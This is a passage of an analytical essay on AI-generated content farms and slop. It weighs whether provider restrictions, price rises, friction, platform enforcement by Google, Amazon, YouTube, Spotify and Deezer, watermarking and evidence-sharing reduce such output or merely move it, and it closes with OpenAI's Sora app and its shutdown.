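There is little direct evidence on whether restrictions reduce output or move it. The agency behind 70 French fake news sites used Claude, and the spam operation AkiraBot used GPT-4o mini, then one of OpenAI's cheapest models. But the best-documented cases come from providers' reports, which can cover only their own customers. A content farm that runs Ministral on a graphics card leaves no record with any model provider, so the known cases probably exaggerate how much content farms depend on the big American companies.

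The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that had earlier used OpenAI's models, was running its own modified copies of Meta's Llama 3. This shows that switching to self-run models is practical, though a propaganda network has more reason to hide than a publisher of travel guides.

Honest businesses are also switching to cheaper open models to save money. *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, whose company sells access to such models, described this shift. A content farm may therefore switch without any provider having refused it.

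### What a tenfold price rise would do

If providers can't keep these customers out, perhaps they could price them out. Suppose a web page earns $5 in advertising per 1,000 views, or half a cent a view. That rate is an assumption, and real rates vary a great deal with the subject and the readers' country. The number of views an article needs to cover its generation cost is then

views = cost of the article in cents / 0.5

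At Amazon's price for Ergo, an article costs 0.4 cents, so one view pays for it. If the price rose tenfold, the article would cost 4 cents, and it would take eight views to cover that.

A site with 10,000 articles that get 100 views each would earn $5,000. Generating the text costs $40 today and would cost $400 after the price rise, so the site would keep $4,600 instead of $4,960, before other expenses. That 7% fall gives it little reason to close. If only one provider raised its price, the site could switch to Mistral Small 4 and pay $7.50.

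Every provider and host would have to raise the price 125-fold, to 50 cents an article, to wipe out this site's profit. A hospital summarising a million records of about the same length would then pay $500,000 instead of $4,000.

The result is much the same for longer works. A 30,000-word travel guide takes about 40,000 tokens, or 12 cents' worth of Ergo's output. A tenfold price rise would add $1.08 to the assumed $1 cost of each guide, so the small-town guides, which earn $3, would still be profitable. An ordinary price rise therefore can't have the same effect as the $5 charge in the economic case for policing. That charge worked because it applied to each published guide, whereas a price per token applies to all usage.

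Video is different because it costs far more to generate. OpenAI charged 10 cents a second for the standard version of its Sora 2 model, so a one-minute video cost $6, not counting failed attempts. YouTube reportedly pays $5 to $7 per 1,000 views from American audiences, so the video needed about 1,000 views to break even. At ten times the price, it would have needed about 10,000, and many videos never get that many. Price could therefore limit mass-produced video for as long as it stays expensive to generate.

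### Friction at the point of generation

Weedon and colleagues discuss kinds of friction such as limits on bulk publishing and automated posting, prompts that encourage people to disclose AI use, and prices that rise with use. The idea is that producers with thin margins will drop out while everyone else barely notices.

Nobody knows whether restrictions work. According to Weedon and colleagues, that depends on how sensitive producers are to price, how quickly they switch between tools, and whether friction reduces their activity or displaces it, and researchers haven't systematically measured any of these. The price example suggests that text producers are not very sensitive to price, but it is a calculation based on an assumed advertising rate. A real producer might give up over a small inconvenience, such as having to approve each post by hand.

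A provider could easily overestimate how much a restriction reduces output. Suppose a new limit cuts the bulk articles its model writes from 1,000,000 a month to 400,000. If the same customers produce 550,000 of the missing 600,000 with other models, total output falls by only 50,000. The provider's records show only the drop of 600,000. A search engine is in a better position to estimate the change in total output, since it indexes articles regardless of which model wrote them.

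People on all three sides are currently guessing about whether a limit reduces output or moves it, but a model provider and a search engine could test this together. The provider would apply the limit to a randomly chosen half of its new bulk customers, and the search engine would compare how fast the two groups' websites grew. The test would need the customers' web addresses and some care over privacy.

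### What happened when platforms acted

Distribution platforms have tried more than providers have, and some have published figures.

Google's March 2024 rule on "scaled content abuse" bars websites from producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them. This is consistent with Google's earlier statement to 404 Media, reported in *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, that it did not focus on whether an AI or a human wrote an article. In April 2024 Google said that the new rules, together with changes to its ranking, had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. That is a large effect, but Google measured it itself, and outsiders could not repeat the measurement.

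Later figures from the advertising business are less encouraging. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites data from the ad measurement firm DoubleVerify showing that the number of AI slop sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and traffic to them quadrupled. Requests for ads on such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. DoubleVerify sells protection against bad ad placements, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The growth also can't show that Google's rule failed, because there might have been even more sites without it. But the traffic shows that many readers still reach these sites.

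Individual cases suggest that enforcement can hurt producers. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month, some under the names of invented experts. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, which took no lasting action when the reporters first asked about it. That appeared to change after the investigation was published, and within two weeks the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily (Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*). The publicity may have contributed as much as anything Google did.

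At half a cent each, 50 million monthly views would bring in $250,000. Ergo could write 10,000 articles for $40. If a provider had refused the company, it would have had to spend the $40 elsewhere, but Google could take away most of the $250,000.

*Legacy Games Media Site VideoGamer Completely Removed From Google* (Coleman) reports that Google also removed VideoGamer, a games site founded in 2004, from its search results after the site's new owner, ClickOut Media, started publishing AI-generated articles. But an owner with several sites can survive the loss of one. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes another use of AI by the same company, a "ghost" reporter that took over a dismissed journalist's byline.

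Amazon has limited authors to three new self-published books a day, or 1,095 a year, since September 2023. The romance writer who released more than 200 novels in a year used less than a fifth of that allowance, and the publisher of the 500 travel guides could upload them all in under six months. The limit may have stopped a few extreme cases, but monthly releases kept growing, and Reimers and Waldfogel's counts show them climbing past 300,000 two years after it began.

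Weedon and colleagues report that by mid-2025 YouTube had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels clearly engaged in automated slop production. Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, later opened a new YouTube account and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI slop. Without a similar count from before the change, we can't tell whether that share rose or fell. Kapwing also found in January 2026 that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on its list had disappeared or lost their videos.

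Websites have more ways to earn than YouTube channels do, so cutting off one source of advertising might affect them less. According to Digiday's *AI slop myths, debunked*, DeepSee.io, which analyses sites for advertisers, examined about 20,000 sites in August 2025 and flagged 70% as content farms. Of the flagged sites, 54% were offering space in automated ad auctions, so if advertisers shut those sites out, about 6,400 others would be unaffected.

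Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months, not all of them made with AI. Since 2024 it has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, which takes away the reward for uploading thousands of songs that hardly anyone plays. Spotify did not say how uploads or listening changed as a result.

Deezer has published the most on this question. In 2025 it began labelling AI-generated tracks and excluding them from its recommendations. It also pays nothing for fraudulent streams, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Uploads of AI tracks still rose, from about 10,000 a day in January 2025 to 90,000 in June 2026. One likely reason is that music distributors send each track to many services at once, often for a flat annual fee, so leaving out Deezer would save the uploader nothing.

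AI music still accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, although that is up from about 0.5% in 2025. In July 2026 the company announced that it would also delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months (Belfiore (2026), *Deezer*). Deleting unplayed tracks tidies the catalogue but can't reduce listening. A platform can apparently keep most AI music away from listeners without reducing how much of it people make, which is most of what people worried about wasted attention want.

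### Watermarks, shared signals and free accounts

Providers could make this work easier for platforms. One way is to watermark their text. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before the model picks each word, and the model leans slightly towards one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many of the *n* words fall in the favoured half, *g*, and compare that with chance:

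z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 600 of 1,000 words are favoured, z is 6.3, which would practically never happen by chance. In a 50-word message with the same 60% share, z is only 1.4, and about one human message in ten would score at least that high. So a watermark could identify a travel guide but not the loan broker's texts.

A publisher can remove the mark for pennies by having another model rewrite the guide, or avoid it by using an open-weight model and leaving out the watermarking code. Other software can strip Sora 2's visible watermark from videos, according to Digiday, and Weedon and colleagues found in a sample of slop that creators easily covered such marks with their own branding. Watermarks will mostly catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI, which may still include many lazy publishers.

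Sharing evidence could do more, because it can still work after a customer switches models. When Anthropic banned the agency with 70 fake news sites, the agency could have moved to Ergo or Mistral. If Anthropic gave Google the sites' addresses, Google could check the sites against its own rules and drop them from Discover, and changing models would not bring the readers back. Google could also tell providers about networks it had caught.

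A provider's warning about a customer is more useful if the recipient can verify it. The recipient can check a claim that 70 named sites have one operator and invented journalists, and that claim reveals much less than the customer's prompts would. A warning that the customer "makes slop" would be close to useless, because three professional editors couldn't agree on what slop is.

Limits on free accounts are the cheapest measure for a provider. Some of the search spam that Anthropic found with Clio came from free accounts. A daily cap would force a bulk producer either to pay or to open more accounts, which are easier to detect as a group. Paying requires a card, which helps link one account to another. But $40 for 10,000 articles won't deter a serious business. A cap is more likely to deter casual producers, along with some students who have a lot to translate.

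### OpenAI's own video feed

Providers don't always want less of this material. OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025 to win some of the attention, "and potentially advertising dollars", that short videos attract on TikTok and YouTube, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI shutting down Sora* (2026). Restricting mass-produced video at that point would have meant restricting the material OpenAI's own feed depended on.

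OpenAI's Sora app had 100,000 downloads on its first day despite requiring an invitation, but by January 2026 it had dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States (Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026)). When OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March, its spokesperson pointed to growing demand for computing power and to research on robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that the company wanted to put its money and chips into business products. These are commercial reasons that don't depend on the quality of the videos.

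OpenAI also stopped selling the model to developers. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the end of access through the app and website and 24 September as the end for businesses that built on the model. A major provider's withdrawal from a whole medium is a far stronger restriction than any limit on bulk use. Apparently nobody has published a count of AI videos on YouTube before and after the withdrawal, which would have been useful evidence. Producers could also move to Google's Veo or the Chinese models Kling and Seedance.

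The shortage of computing power gives providers their own reason to limit free users who generate videos all day, because those users take up capacity that paying businesses want. It doesn't give them the same reason to limit text, because a content farm that buys 10,000 articles for $40 uses very little capacity. Half an hour of a reviewer's time, at $40 an hour, would cost the provider half of what that customer paid.
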